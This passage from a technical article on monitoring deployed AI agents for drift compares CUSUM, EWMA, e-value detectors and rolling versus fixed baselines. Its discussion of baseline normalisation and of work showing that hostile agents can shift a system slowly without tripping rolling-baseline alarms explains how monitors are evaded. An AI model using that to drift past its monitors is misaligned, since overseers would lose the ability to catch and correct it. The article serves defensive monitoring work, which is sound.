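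But the harm grows faster than the delay. If the example agent's rate kept rising at the slope of case B, the agent would have escalated 53 extra tasks by day 32 and 149 by day 54. In case B, however, the rate stops rising at 12%, so the shift stops getting easier for the Shewhart chart to detect. The results for steady climbs are therefore a cautious estimate of what an operator gains from a CUSUM or EWMA when drift levels off.

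The choice between CUSUM and EWMA also matters little for steady climbs. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* and his EWMA page reproduce figures that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 for charts with equal false-alarm rates. At a drift of 0.01σ per reading, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 took 62 readings on average to raise an alarm and a comparable EWMA took 59. At 0.05σ, the figures were 22 and 21. The CUSUM's allowance, k, makes more difference. At 0.0005σ per reading, a CUSUM with k = 0.25 took 345 readings and one with k = 0.75 took 470. At 1σ per reading, the larger allowance was slightly faster. A small k therefore suits an operator concerned mostly with very slow drift. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the noise-free alarm in case B comes on day 37 instead of day 42, at about the false-alarm rate of a three-σ chart.

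Statisticians have also designed tests that fit a straight line to the recent readings and measure how much better it fits them than the baseline does. These tests can outperform both charts when the change is linear, but they require more computation, and few operators know in advance what shape the drift will take.

### Comparing two windows of data

All these charts monitor the mean, which can stay the same while the distribution changes. If an agent that used about 10 tool calls in every run begins to use 5 in half of its runs and 15 in the other half, the mean is still about 10. A test that compares the distribution in a recent window with that in a reference window would easily detect this change.

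The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of readings at or below x in each window. In the example, half of the recent runs use nine calls or fewer, compared with almost none before, so D is close to 0.5. With 1,000 runs in each window, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

This breadth makes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test weak when only a rate changes. If the operator compares 5,600 tasks at 10% with 5,600 at 12%, the test statistic D is 0.02, which is below the usual 5% threshold of 0.026, so the test misses the change. Comparing the two proportions directly gives a difference of 3.4 standard errors, which is significant. The figure is 3.4 rather than 5 because the reference window now has noise too. For a metric with only two outcomes, such as whether a task was escalated,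 the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is worse than a comparison of rates and has no offsetting advantage.

The population stability index, another two-window measure, is familiar from credit scoring, where *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) lists stability indices among the usual monitoring tools. The operator sorts readings into categories and computes

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of category i in the reference window and the recent one. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. For an escalation rate that rises from 10% to 12%, the index is 0.004. The rate would have to reach 21% before the index passed 0.1. More data would not help, because the rule of thumb ignores sample size. An operator who applies it to an escalation rate will miss case B permanently.

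ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a growing window of recent readings and compares the mean of the older part with the mean of the newer part at many possible dividing points. If any difference is too large to be chance, it drops the older part. The window is therefore long in stable periods, which makes small shifts easier to detect, and short after a change. Because ADWIN makes so many comparisons, its threshold has to be strict, which delays the detection of small shifts. Dropping the older readings also replaces the baseline without human approval.

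A CUSUM on the size of the deviations can detect when an agent's readings become more erratic around the same mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a version by Hawkins that uses the square root of |z_t|, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one while nothing has changed. It detects a 32% increase in σ after 34 readings on average, compared with 158 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity with the same false-alarm rate. A shift in the mean also raises this CUSUM, so the operator has to read it together with an ordinary one.

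### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

Two-window tests usually come with a significance level, such as 5%, which is the risk of a false alarm from a single test planned in advance. An operator who tests each new day's data at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm within 40 days.

Testing all the data so far, instead of each day separately, reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them. With 50 daily tests of the growing total, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%, and if the tests continue long enough, a false alarm is certain. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that this happens because an ordinary test fixes the sample size in advance, so looking early and stopping when the result is striking invalidates it.

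Control charts account for repeated checks because their limits are set from average run lengths. But those run lengths depend on assumptions about the noise. Anytime-valid methods need weaker assumptions and let the operator check as often as they like.

Most of these methods use e-values. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose expected value, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It can be thought of as the payout from a bet of one unit against the baseline at fair or unfavourable odds. For the example agent, the operator could bet that the escalation rate is 12% rather than 10%. Each escalated task then multiplies the stake by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and each completed task multiplies it by 0.88/0.90 ≈ 0.978. If the true rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is

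0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.978 = 1,

so the operator can't expect to profit. If the true rate is below 10%, the bet loses money on average.

The operator multiplies the results together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 0.01. Ville proved in 1939 that if nothing has changed, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts.

A day with 20 escalations multiplies the stake by 0.67, and a day with 24 multiplies it by 1.52. The stake breaks even at 22 escalations, almost the same as the 22.1 above which the CUSUM total grows. The two thresholds nearly match because the logarithm of the product of the daily multipliers is a running total with an allowance, so it behaves like a CUSUM that never resets.

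Never resetting the stake keeps the monitor's lifetime risk of a false alarm at or below 1%, but it makes the monitor slow to detect a change that comes late. After 100 days with 20 escalations each, the stake has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁷, and it would take another 95 days at 12% to return to 1.

*E-detectors* (2022) solves the problem by placing a new bet every day and adding up the results. If m_t is the day's multiplier, the sum follows the rule

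R_t = (R_{t−1} + 1) × m_t.

Setting the alarm threshold at R_t = 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days before a false alarm. In case B without noise, such a monitor raises an alarm on day 39, close to the CUSUM's day 42. The operator doesn't have to guess the new rate precisely, because the average of several e-detectors, such as ones tuned to 11%, 12% and 15%, is also a valid e-detector.

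*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) notes that every rule that limits the probability of any false alarm amounts to a threshold on a product of the first kind, while change detection more often relies on average run length. A guaranteed average run length is usually the better choice for an agent that will run for years, because an occasional false alarm is acceptable.

These methods are useful mainly because they work where nobody can write down the distribution of normal readings. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors provide the first procedures with a provable average run length for many such problems. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that this matters particularly for language models, because classical methods often need a known or simple distribution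 before the change, which is impractical for free text.

*Who Drifted* (2026) directly compares methods for detecting changes in a language model that grades another model's answers. When there was no drift, a rolling z-test raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A Page–Hinkley test kept to its intended false-alarm rate after calibration, but missed a subtle drift in which the grader became more lenient. An e-value method had a false-alarm rate of 3% without calibration data, and detected 97% of each type of drift on the first dataset and 83% to 100% on the second. The researchers designed the e-value method and chose the tests, so independent comparisons would be useful, but the theory of repeated testing does predict that a rolling z-test would fail in this way.

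These guarantees hold only if the baseline is right. If the operator enters 10% when the agent's normal rate is 10.5%, the bet is no longer fair, and false alarms can come sooner than guaranteed.

### Readings that depend on one another

The charts above assume that each day's noise is independent of the next day's. Xie argues that this is seldom true of deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and prompts depend on what came before. She still treats monitoring as a change-point problem, but suggests testing for a change in how each reading depends on the past, rather than in the distribution of readings alone. She also recommends tying each alarm to a specific response, such as recalibration, a fallback system or human review. Her article is a discussion piece without experiments, so it supports the framing but not any particular detector.

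Dependence between daily readings can greatly increase a CUSUM's false alarm rate. Suppose half of each day's deviation carries over to the next day, perhaps because difficult cases take several days to resolve. Over long periods, the sum of these deviations has about 1.7 times the standard deviation it would have if the readings were independent. Runs of high days are then common even when the agent hasn't changed, and the CUSUM raises false alarms many times as often as its tables suggest.

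A common remedy for correlated readings is to predict each reading from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors, which are roughly independent. But the predictions soon adapt to the change. Tang (2011), in *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, describes this as "forecast recovery". In one example, each reading keeps 90% of the previous reading's deviation, and a lasting shift in the readings shifts the errors by only a tenth as much. In another, the shift in the errors practically disappears after 50 readings.

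After a step, the first prediction error shows the full change. Gradual drift never produces such an error, because each day's increase is small and the prediction already reflects most of the earlier increases. If half of each deviation carries over, the final shift in case B is 0.94σ in the original readings but only 0.47σ in the prediction errors. It may be better to chart the original readings and raise the alarm limit until the false-alarm rate on past data is acceptable.

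E-values handle some forms of dependence without any such correction. Earlier tasks may influence later ones, and the bet on the example agent remains fair or unfavourable as long as the chance that the next task is escalated, given everything observed so far, never exceeds 10%. If a tool outage temporarily raises that chance to 50%, the guarantee no longer applies, and an alarm may reflect the outage rather than a lasting change.

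### CUSUM on language models

A CUSUM approaches the shortest possible detection delay as false alarms become rarer, if the operator knows the distributions before and after the change. With language models, operators have to estimate these distributions. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied the theory to detecting when a model starts inventing facts partway through an answer. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens, but the study's trained detector took much longer.

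The statistical monitor that Dubey tested on agent runs was also a CUSUM, applied to how surprising each step was compared with healthy runs. Without recalibration, it raised far too many false alarms on a new language model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite problem, missed drift. A CUSUM rule developed on long dialogues with GPT-4o mini and applied unchanged to two other models detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A threshold rule on a different score caught 11 of 18 with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 dialogues without drift, respectively.

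Both studies concern changes within a single run or dialogue, so they do not measure how a CUSUM would perform on a daily escalation rate. They suggest, however, that k, h and the baseline need to be set separately for each model. Even recalibration can't fix a problem found in the dialogue study. When models worked with their full conversation history, their performance began to decline at the first turn, so the baseline readings already included the decline.

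## Should the baseline stay fixed or move with the agent?

A CUSUM catches case B on day 42 only if the operator keeps comparing new readings with the original 10%. That standard can become outdated as the agent's memory grows and its owners give it new kinds of work, and some changes in its behaviour are improvements. With a fixed baseline, every lasting change counts as a deviation. A rolling baseline avoids this by eventually treating lasting changes as normal, including harmful ones.

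### The case for a moving baseline

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, 2026 guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends a rolling baseline. The operator collects two to four weeks of readings to set the baseline, then keeps updating it. The update windows are weekly for an agent under active development and monthly or longer for a stable one. AWS argues that normal behaviour shifts as an agent matures, so a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous".

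On a three-σ chart, that would take a large change. If the example agent's escalation rate settled at 12% for a good reason, only 2% to 4% of daily readings would cross the old limit. A CUSUM with the old baseline would raise alarms more often, about every 11 days, even if the operator reset it after each one. Charts that are better at finding slow drift also repeat alarms more often about changes the operator has already accepted.

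An outdated baseline can also hide faults. Suppose an improvement cuts the example agent's escalation rate from 10% to 5%. The old upper limit of 16.4% would not flag a day at 15%, three times the new rate. A baseline of 5% would put the limit at 9.6%, and the same day would be 6.5σ above the mean.

The best evidence for adapting the baseline predates AI agents. *Robust and Rapid Adaption for Concept Drift in Software System Anomaly Detection* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes StepWise, a system at the Chinese search engine Sogou. Sogou's metrics, such as page views and response times, had more than 3,000 lasting shifts a day, and operators expected over 80% of them. Nearly all the shifts came from software changes, such as moving traffic between servers.

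When StepWise finds a shift, it checks whether a recent software change explains it, and an operator confirms whether the shift was expected. If the shift was unexpected, the operator reverses the software change. If the shift was expected, StepWise fits a straight line relating the new readings to old ones from the same time of day and uses it to convert new readings to the old scale, so the existing detectors keep working without new settings.

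Ma and colleagues tested seven common detectors on 288 metrics over six months. StepWise raised their F1 scores after expected shifts by an average of 206% compared with no adaptation. Much of that average comes from one very weak detector, whose score rose from 5% to 48%. The median improvement was 135%.

An outdated baseline can cause both false alarms and missed anomalies, as the results for a moving-average detector show. The detector already used a rolling mean over the last 30 minutes, but its limits had kept their old width. After upward shifts, StepWise cut its false alarms from 10,360 readings to 1,418, while recall fell from 100% to 93%. After downward shifts, the unadapted detector caught only 19% of anomalies because its limits were too wide. StepWise raised that to 91%, but precision fell from 90% to 61%.

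The study supports changing the baseline after an operator has approved the shift. It did not test a baseline that updates automatically with every change. StepWise looked for shifts over six-minute windows, so its results are little evidence about drift that takes weeks.

The AWS guidance includes no test results, and its advice conflicts with one of its aims. Its first example of what monitoring should catch is "a slowly rising escalation rate", and it warns that static thresholds miss gradual drift. That is true when a threshold is applied to each reading separately, but a rolling baseline doesn't solve the problem, because it moves with the drift. Accumulating evidence of drift from a fixed baseline does solve it.

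*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which monitors with adaptive baselines detected four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift and cost spikes, faster than static thresholds did. This comparison also doesn't show whether the static thresholds were slower because their baseline was fixed or because they were applied to one reading at a time.

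### The case for a fixed baseline

A rolling baseline can show only that an agent differs from its recent past. Suppose case B happened four times in a year, so that each quarter the escalation rate rose by 2 points and then levelled off. By the end of the year, the agent would escalate 18% of its tasks, which is 16 more tasks a day than at the start, but its typical score against a 30-day baseline would never have exceeded 0.4σ.

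Security teams call this problem "baseline normalisation". *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that common network monitoring tools detect abrupt deviations well but may become less sensitive to odd behaviour that persists.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, compared the two kinds of baseline on a simulated agent with six tools. From step 50 of a 300-step run, the agent's choices moved steadily from mostly safe tools to mostly riskier ones, without breaking a rule. A rolling detector with a 30-step window compared the agent's recent tool choices with the agent's history. Its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end. Fernandez attributes the fall to "reference contamination", meaning the drifted behaviour had entered the baseline. A second score, which used a reference frozen at the start, kept growing.

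This evidence is weaker than it seems. Each scenario was simulated only once, and with 30 steps and six tools, noise could account for part of the fall. In two of the three scenarios, the rolling score still ended above the frozen one, though the two are not directly comparable because the frozen score also included the riskiness of the tools and how far the agent had delegated its work. In the third scenario, the drift was entirely in delegation, which the rolling detector did not measure, so the frozen score's advantage there did not come from its baseline.

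### Five agents and fifty questions

The most thorough comparison is in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* by Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026). They simulated five agents built on GPT-4o mini, each with a database of remembered questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The other ten represented matters such as the weather, and each one's correct answer had a 4% chance of changing at every step.

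Each agent started with a different share of the answers and learned the rest from the others. At every step, it asked a randomly chosen agent five questions and stored any useful replies. Agents that favoured recent memories kept up reasonably well when answers changed. Agents that stuck with what they had first learned soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the questions whose answers changed, which is no better than guessing. Their behaviour barely changed, so a monitor that measured only distance from the starting point would have rated them as stable while their answers went out of date.

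To chart the whole system, the researchers reduced its state to one number per step:

1. They put the questions to every agent and converted the answers into embeddings.
2. They measured how much the answers differed between every agent at every step and every other agent and step. The distance is D = ‖X − X′‖/M, where X and X′ are two tables of embedded answers, M is the number of questions and ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences.
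3. They placed each agent at each step as a point on a line, so that the gaps between points matched these distances as closely as possible.
4. They compared the five points from each step with the five from every other step, and placed the steps themselves on a second line in the same way.

Each step's reading is its position on the second line. Readings have no natural unit, but the agents gave similar answers at steps with similar readings.

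A fixed chart, with limits calculated from steps 100 to 300, soon raised repeated false alarms. The readings had drifted below the lower limit only because the agents were learning new answers, as intended. A rolling chart, with limits calculated from the previous 200 steps, followed the readings and raised few alarms.

The researchers then made one agent give a preset wrong reply to a growing share of the questions it received, starting at step 400 and rising to 75%. The rolling chart raised several alarms in a row when the fault reached full strength within ten steps. When the fault took 800 steps to build up, the chart's limits moved with the readings, which mostly stayed inside them. The slow fault also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast fault but partly recovered, whereas after the slow one it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

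Helm and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 100 replications each with no fault, a fault that built up over 100 steps, and a fault that built up over 800 steps. They used rolling charts with limits at two, three and five σ. The faster fault produced a sharp peak in alarms at all three limits. The slower fault raised fewer alarms at each limit, and at five σ the results were almost the same as with no fault.

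Running a language model in several hundred simulations would have cost too much, so these replications used a simple rule that looked up stored answers. The rule behaved much like the language model in a side-by-side comparison. The replications are therefore good evidence of how wrong answers spread through shared memories, but weaker evidence of what language models would do in other settings.

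The researchers also did not run the fixed chart on the faulty systems, so they have no direct evidence that it would have distinguished the slow fault from the chart's many false alarms. Their method calculates all the positions at once, so each reading depends on later data. A live version would have to measure new steps against a fixed reference period, so even a monitor with rolling limits would depend on a fixed baseline.

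### What happens when the window fills

Helm and colleagues explain the rolling chart's weakness with a lemma. If every reading from time t* onwards is higher by a constant δ, and the baseline window holds w readings, then from time t* + w the probability of an alarm is exactly the false-alarm rate again.

Once the window holds only shifted readings, the new reading and the window mean both include the shift δ, so it cancels out of the score. The shift doesn't change the standard deviation. The chart can therefore detect the shift only while readings from before it remain in the window.

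Even during that period, the signal fades. If j of the w readings in the window have already shifted, the expected score is about

(1 − j/w) × δ/σ.

If the example agent jumped from 10% to 12% overnight, a chart with a 30-day rolling baseline would initially show a shift of 0.94σ. That shift would shrink to 0.47σ after 15 days and to zero after 30. Straight-line drift is even harder to detect with this chart.

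A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same problem. It adds up deviations from the baseline, but these shrink to zero as the window fills with data from after the change. After the same overnight jump, a CUSUM with an allowance of k = 0.5 and a rolling 30-day baseline would, without noise, climb to about 3.3 and then fall, never reaching its limit of 5. With a fixed baseline, it would pass the limit on day 12. In case B, the CUSUM with the rolling baseline would stay at zero because the typical score stays below the allowance. Reducing the allowance to 0.25 would let the total reach about 2.7, still below the limit of 8 needed for that setting.

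Short windows have another cost. For normal noise, Helm and colleagues derive the rolling chart's false-alarm rate as

α = P(|T| > k√(w/(w + 1))),

where k is now the width of the limits in standard deviations and T follows Student's t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal because the chart has to estimate σ from only w readings. With three-σ limits, the rate is 0.3% for a window of 200 readings, 0.6% for 30 and 3.1% for seven. A chart of daily readings with a weekly rolling baseline would therefore raise a false alarm about once a month, and still miss case B.

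### How much of the trade-off is proved?

The lemma assumes that readings are independent and come from one unchanging distribution until the shift. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that real systems and their own simulation violate this assumption, but this barely affects the lemma's main point. If a fault adds the same amount to every reading, then once the window is full, each day's score is exactly what it would have been without the fault, even if the readings are dependent or were already drifting for other reasons. It matters more that the shift is constant. A fault that also makes readings more erratic, or that comes and goes, can continue to trigger alarms.

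The wider trade-off is less well supported. Helm and colleagues require that legitimate change not raise a monitor's false-alarm rate and that the monitor detect harmful drift. Their theorem is that a rolling baseline meets only the first requirement and a fixed baseline only the second. They prove that each baseline fails one requirement, but not that it meets the other.

For the rolling baseline, they prove under several assumptions that enough hostile agents can slowly shift the system by a limited amount without noticeably raising the alarm rate. For the fixed baseline, they prove that a legitimate shift larger than the control limit causes false alarms. They put the probability of an alarm close to 1, which is too high for a single reading. A shift exactly as large as the limit gives each reading about a 50% chance of crossing it, but over many readings an alarm is practically certain.

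A fixed baseline alone does not guarantee detection, since a fixed three-σ chart has about a 74% chance of raising no alarm throughout the climb in case B. A rolling chart still raises false alarms when a legitimate change is sudden, as many model updates are.

The assumption of stable readings is a bigger problem here than it was for the lemma. The proof about hostile agents treats the system as stable apart from their interference, but the operator of a stable system could keep a fixed baseline. The choice is difficult only when the system is also changing for good reasons, which the proof doesn't cover. The simulation does cover that case and supports the same conclusion, but only in one artificial setting. The proof also assumes a particular relationship between the number of wrong answers and the size of the shift, and the researchers did not derive that relationship from observed agents.

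Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary. If legitimate and harmful drift produce identical readings, no test of those readings can tell them apart. But an operator can also consult a log of approved changes, read some of the runs or give the agent test questions with known answers. The conjecture holds only "under appropriate regularity conditions", which Helm and colleagues have not specified, so it is unclear whether it applies to a monitor with this extra information.

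### Two baselines at once

As a compromise, operators can run two baselines, a short one to detect sudden changes and a longer one to detect slow drift.

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for product recommendations at the US retailer Target. Every four hours, a language model rates a sample of recommendations from 1 to 10, and the system records the share with poor ratings. One check compares the latest run with the previous seven days and warns if the poor share has risen by 15 percentage points. The other compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average and warns at a gap of 10 points. Both checks also have limits for the average rating.

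Both baselines roll, so the second check has the same weakness as the first, only on a longer time scale. The middle of the 30-day window is 11.5 days older than the middle of the seven-day window. If the poor share rises steadily by b points a day, the gap between the two averages levels off at 11.5b points, so it reaches 10 points only if b is at least 0.87. A rise of 0.8 points a day would trigger neither of these warnings, although it would add 24 points in a month.

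Tighter limits would not be enough for the example agent. In case B, the gap between its seven-day and 30-day averages peaks at 0.58 points, which is less than the 0.70-point standard deviation that noise alone gives that gap. By contrast, the 30-day average eventually rises five standard errors above the original 10%, so at least one of the two baselines has to stay fixed.

Nesen and colleagues chose their limits by judgement and have not yet measured detection delays or false-alarm rates. The wider system has run for over six months and uncovered two confirmed faults, but the researchers credit these finds to its ratings of individual recommendations, not to the drift checks. They intend the drift checks to complement regular re-scoring of a fixed set of examples, which would reveal a change in the language model that does the rating. *Who Drifted* uses a similar fixed set with human labels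 that never change.

Pairing a rolling baseline with a fixed one keeps both kinds of information, but the two can conflict. After a legitimate change, the rolling chart returns to normal while the fixed one keeps raising alarms, so someone still has to decide whether the new level is acceptable.

### A cap on the total distance

Another compromise lets the baseline roll but limits how far it can move from the original. The operator of the example agent might accept any 30-day average up to 11.5%. Noise gives that average a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so an unchanged agent would rarely reach the cap. In case B, the average would reach the cap on day 45, only a few days after the CUSUM's alarm.

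The operator sets the cap on practical rather than statistical grounds, according to how much change is tolerable. With a cap of 11.5%, the people who take over escalated tasks would receive at most three extra cases a day, on average, before an alarm. But drift that stops below the cap, such as a rate that settles at 11.4%, would trigger an alarm only by chance, even if it is harmful and statistically obvious.

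The closest test of this idea comes from medicine. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied how a regulator might approve a long series of software updates. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it beats a reference version on at least one measure of accuracy and is not worse by more than a set margin on any other. One simple policy always compares updates with the original version, and another compares them with the most recently approved version.

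Under the second policy, small losses can add up. If the margin is one percentage point, ten updates could each reduce disease detection by a point while slightly reducing false alarms. Each update would be acceptable, but the tenth version would be ten points worse than the original at detecting disease. The first policy caps the total loss at one point, but it would also allow a greatly improved product to fall back to roughly its original standard.

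In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that accuracy regularly deteriorated under policies without guaranteed error rates, and neither of these two has such a guarantee. Even a cap can fail, because repeated testing gives bad updates many chances to pass by luck. Policies that controlled the error rate across the whole series limited the deterioration without blocking many useful updates. The simulations assumed a constant patient population, a favourable condition that an agent's operator may not have.

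### Re-baselining after a review

The third compromise is to keep the baseline fixed until someone has reviewed a change and approved a new baseline. StepWise is the best-tested example, although the tests used metrics from a search engine.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict rule for agents. When a provider releases a new version of the underlying model, the operator suspends the agent, discards the old baseline, tests the agent again and builds a new baseline before returning it to service. The operator does this because comparing a new model with the old model's baseline may produce false alarms or false reassurance. The paper gives no test results for this rule, which requires the operator to know that the model has changed and to do without the agent until the new baseline is ready.

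Reviews also take work. At Sogou, operators faced thousands of shifts a day, so StepWise had to do most of the sorting for them. An operator with one agent and a dozen metrics has far fewer decisions to make. But under time pressure, they may still approve each new level just to silence the alarm, and re-baselining is then no different from a slow rolling baseline.

A new baseline also takes time to collect. The three changes that harmed Claude Code in spring 2026 came about three weeks apart. An operator who wanted four weeks of readings after each change would not have completed a baseline between the first change and the last. StepWise avoids this delay by converting the new readings to the old scale. An operator could similarly subtract the expected effect of an approved change. If a new policy is expected to add 2 points to the escalation rate, the operator subtracts 2 points from each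 later reading and continues the same CUSUM, which still accumulates any drift beyond those 2 points. This works only if the operator has a good estimate of the effect, for example from running the old and new versions on the same tasks.

Replacing the baseline after an approved update can also hide earlier drift. Suppose an unrelated, approved update reaches the example agent on day 41 of case B, one day before the CUSUM would have raised its alarm. If the operator builds a new baseline from the following weeks, it will include the earlier rise of 2 points, and the CUSUM will never raise an alarm for it. Before replacing a baseline, an operator should check whether the agent still matched the old one just before the update.

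The original baseline remains useful after it has been replaced. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh one, and proposes a simple measure of change between versions:

D = P(the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request),

where an outcome is a type of action, such as answering or escalating. The paper applies the measure to consecutive versions. If each of five updates moved a different 1% of requests from answering to escalating, D would be 0.01 every time, although the fifth update would leave the agent 0.05 away from where it began. OpenAI's goblins grew over successive models in much the same way. Calculating D against the first version as well would show the accumulated change at little extra cost, as long as the operator has kept the first version's answers. Wang builds a similar safeguard into Nautilus Compass,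 which tests any revised set of anchor texts alongside the original set before adopting it.

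## Did the agent change, or did its work change?

An alarm shows that a metric has moved, but not why. When the CUSUM goes off on day 42 of case B, the agent may have changed, or its work may have become harder. The provider may have altered the model behind the agent, a tool may have begun to fail, or the agent's memory may have filled up with bad advice. If a language model produces the metric's scores, that model may have changed. Each explanation calls for a different response. For example, rolling back the agent would not help if the cause was harder work.

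An operator can separate these explanations with comparisons that hold as much as possible constant:

| What may have changed | How to check |
|---|---|
| Task mix | Compare escalation rates within each type of task |
| Model | Send the model the same short prompts as before, without the rest of the agent |
| Tools | Run the same test tasks with live tools and with recorded tool responses |
| Memory | Run the same test tasks with the current memory and with an older copy |
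| Judge | Have the current judge score old runs again |

### The same agent with harder work

Suppose the example agent handles two types of task and always escalates 5% of the simple ones and 25% of the hard ones. If hard tasks make up a share f of its work, the overall rate is

0.05(1 − f) + 0.25f = 0.05 + 0.20f.

When f grows from 25% to 35%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 12%:

| | Simple tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
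|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day, before | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Expected escalations, before | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Tasks per day, after | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Expected escalations, after | 6.5 | 17.5 | 24 |

If the share of hard tasks grows by a quarter of a percentage point a day for 40 days and the two types of task arrive at random, the result is exactly case B. You can't tell from the daily totals alone that the agent is unchanged.

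An agent's pass rate can vary widely with the difficulty of its tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on the same set of operations research problems. The average pass rate was 39.6% on easy tasks, 28.5% on medium ones and 13.7% on hard ones. At those rates, a workload of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard tasks would give an overall pass rate of 31%. Swapping the easy and hard shares would lower it to 23% without any change in the agent.

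### Adjusting for the task mix

The remedy is to compare each outcome with the rate expected for its type. If p_i is the baseline escalation rate for the type of task i, the expected number of escalations on a day is the sum of the p_i, and the adjusted reading is

z_t = (O_t − E_t)/√V_t,

where O_t is the observed number of escalations, E_t = Σ p_i is the expected number, and V_t = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance. The operator then feeds z_t into the same CUSUM as before. On a day with 130 simple and 70 hard tasks, the agent should escalate 24, so a reading of 24 gives a score of zero. The change in the task mix no longer pushes the total upwards.

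The adjusted chart still responds if the agent changes. Suppose the mix stays the same while both escalation rates rise by a fifth over 40 days, to 6% and 30%. The overall rate again reaches 12%, but the agent escalates four more tasks a day than expected, a shift of 0.98σ. Without noise, the adjusted CUSUM raises an alarm on day 40, two days earlier than the unadjusted one. It is slightly faster because the adjustment removes the noise from day-to-day changes in the mix.

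The adjustment can also reveal a change that doesn't show in the overall rate. If both escalation rates rise by a quarter, to 6.25% and 31.25%, while the hard share falls from 25% to 15%, the overall rate stays at 10%. But at the old rates, with the new mix, the agent would be expected to escalate 16 tasks a day, so its 20 escalations are 1.1σ above the expected number.

This method comes from the monitoring of surgery, where a surgeon who accepts frailer patients will probably have more deaths without being any less skilled. Steiner and colleagues introduced the risk-adjusted CUSUM in 2000, using data on heart operations. Their version scores each case separately. To detect an increase in the odds of a bad outcome by a factor R, it adds

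ln R − ln(1 − p_i + Rp_i) if the bad outcome occurs, and −ln(1 − p_i + Rp_i) if it does not.

With R = 1.25, an escalated simple task adds 0.21 to the example agent's total and an escalated hard task adds 0.16, because simple tasks are less likely to be escalated. A completed simple task subtracts 0.01 and a completed hard task subtracts 0.06. As in the ordinary CUSUM, the total cannot fall below zero.

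The adjustment depends on accurate expected rates. Ten days of baseline data contain about 500 hard tasks, so their 25% escalation rate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. With 70 hard tasks a day, an error of that size shifts the expected daily count by 1.4 escalations, or about 0.3σ, and a CUSUM would accumulate that shift every day.

The operator must also assign task types using only information available before the agent starts work. If the operator classifies a task as hard because the agent took more than 30 steps, simple tasks will be classified as hard when the agent begins to struggle, and the adjustment will hide its decline. The adjustment also misses changes within a type. If customers' refund disputes become more complicated but keep the same label, the adjusted chart will still make it look as if the agent got worse.

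An adjusted total can still hide a change confined to one type of work, so it is still useful to chart each type separately. In the experiments in *Who Drifted*, a monitor of overall quality never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, whether it sampled 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected the decline with the same sampling budgets.

### Probe sets

Instead of correcting for changes in the work, an operator can repeatedly give the agent the same test tasks, called a probe set, for example every night. If the escalation rate rises on live work but stays level on the probe set, the cause is probably in the live work or in something the probe set doesn't cover. If both rates rise, the agent or something it depends on has probably changed.

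Even on identical tasks, results vary from run to run. In the *ORAgentBench* runs, the agent solved 18 of 32 easy problems at least once in three attempts but only seven of them every time. Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero does not remove the variation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the measure counts harmless rewording as a difference and both models are small and old. Still, a changed answer to a single probe is little evidence that the agent itself has changed.

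The number of repetitions needed depends on this variation. To detect a change of δ between two versions with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an operator needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

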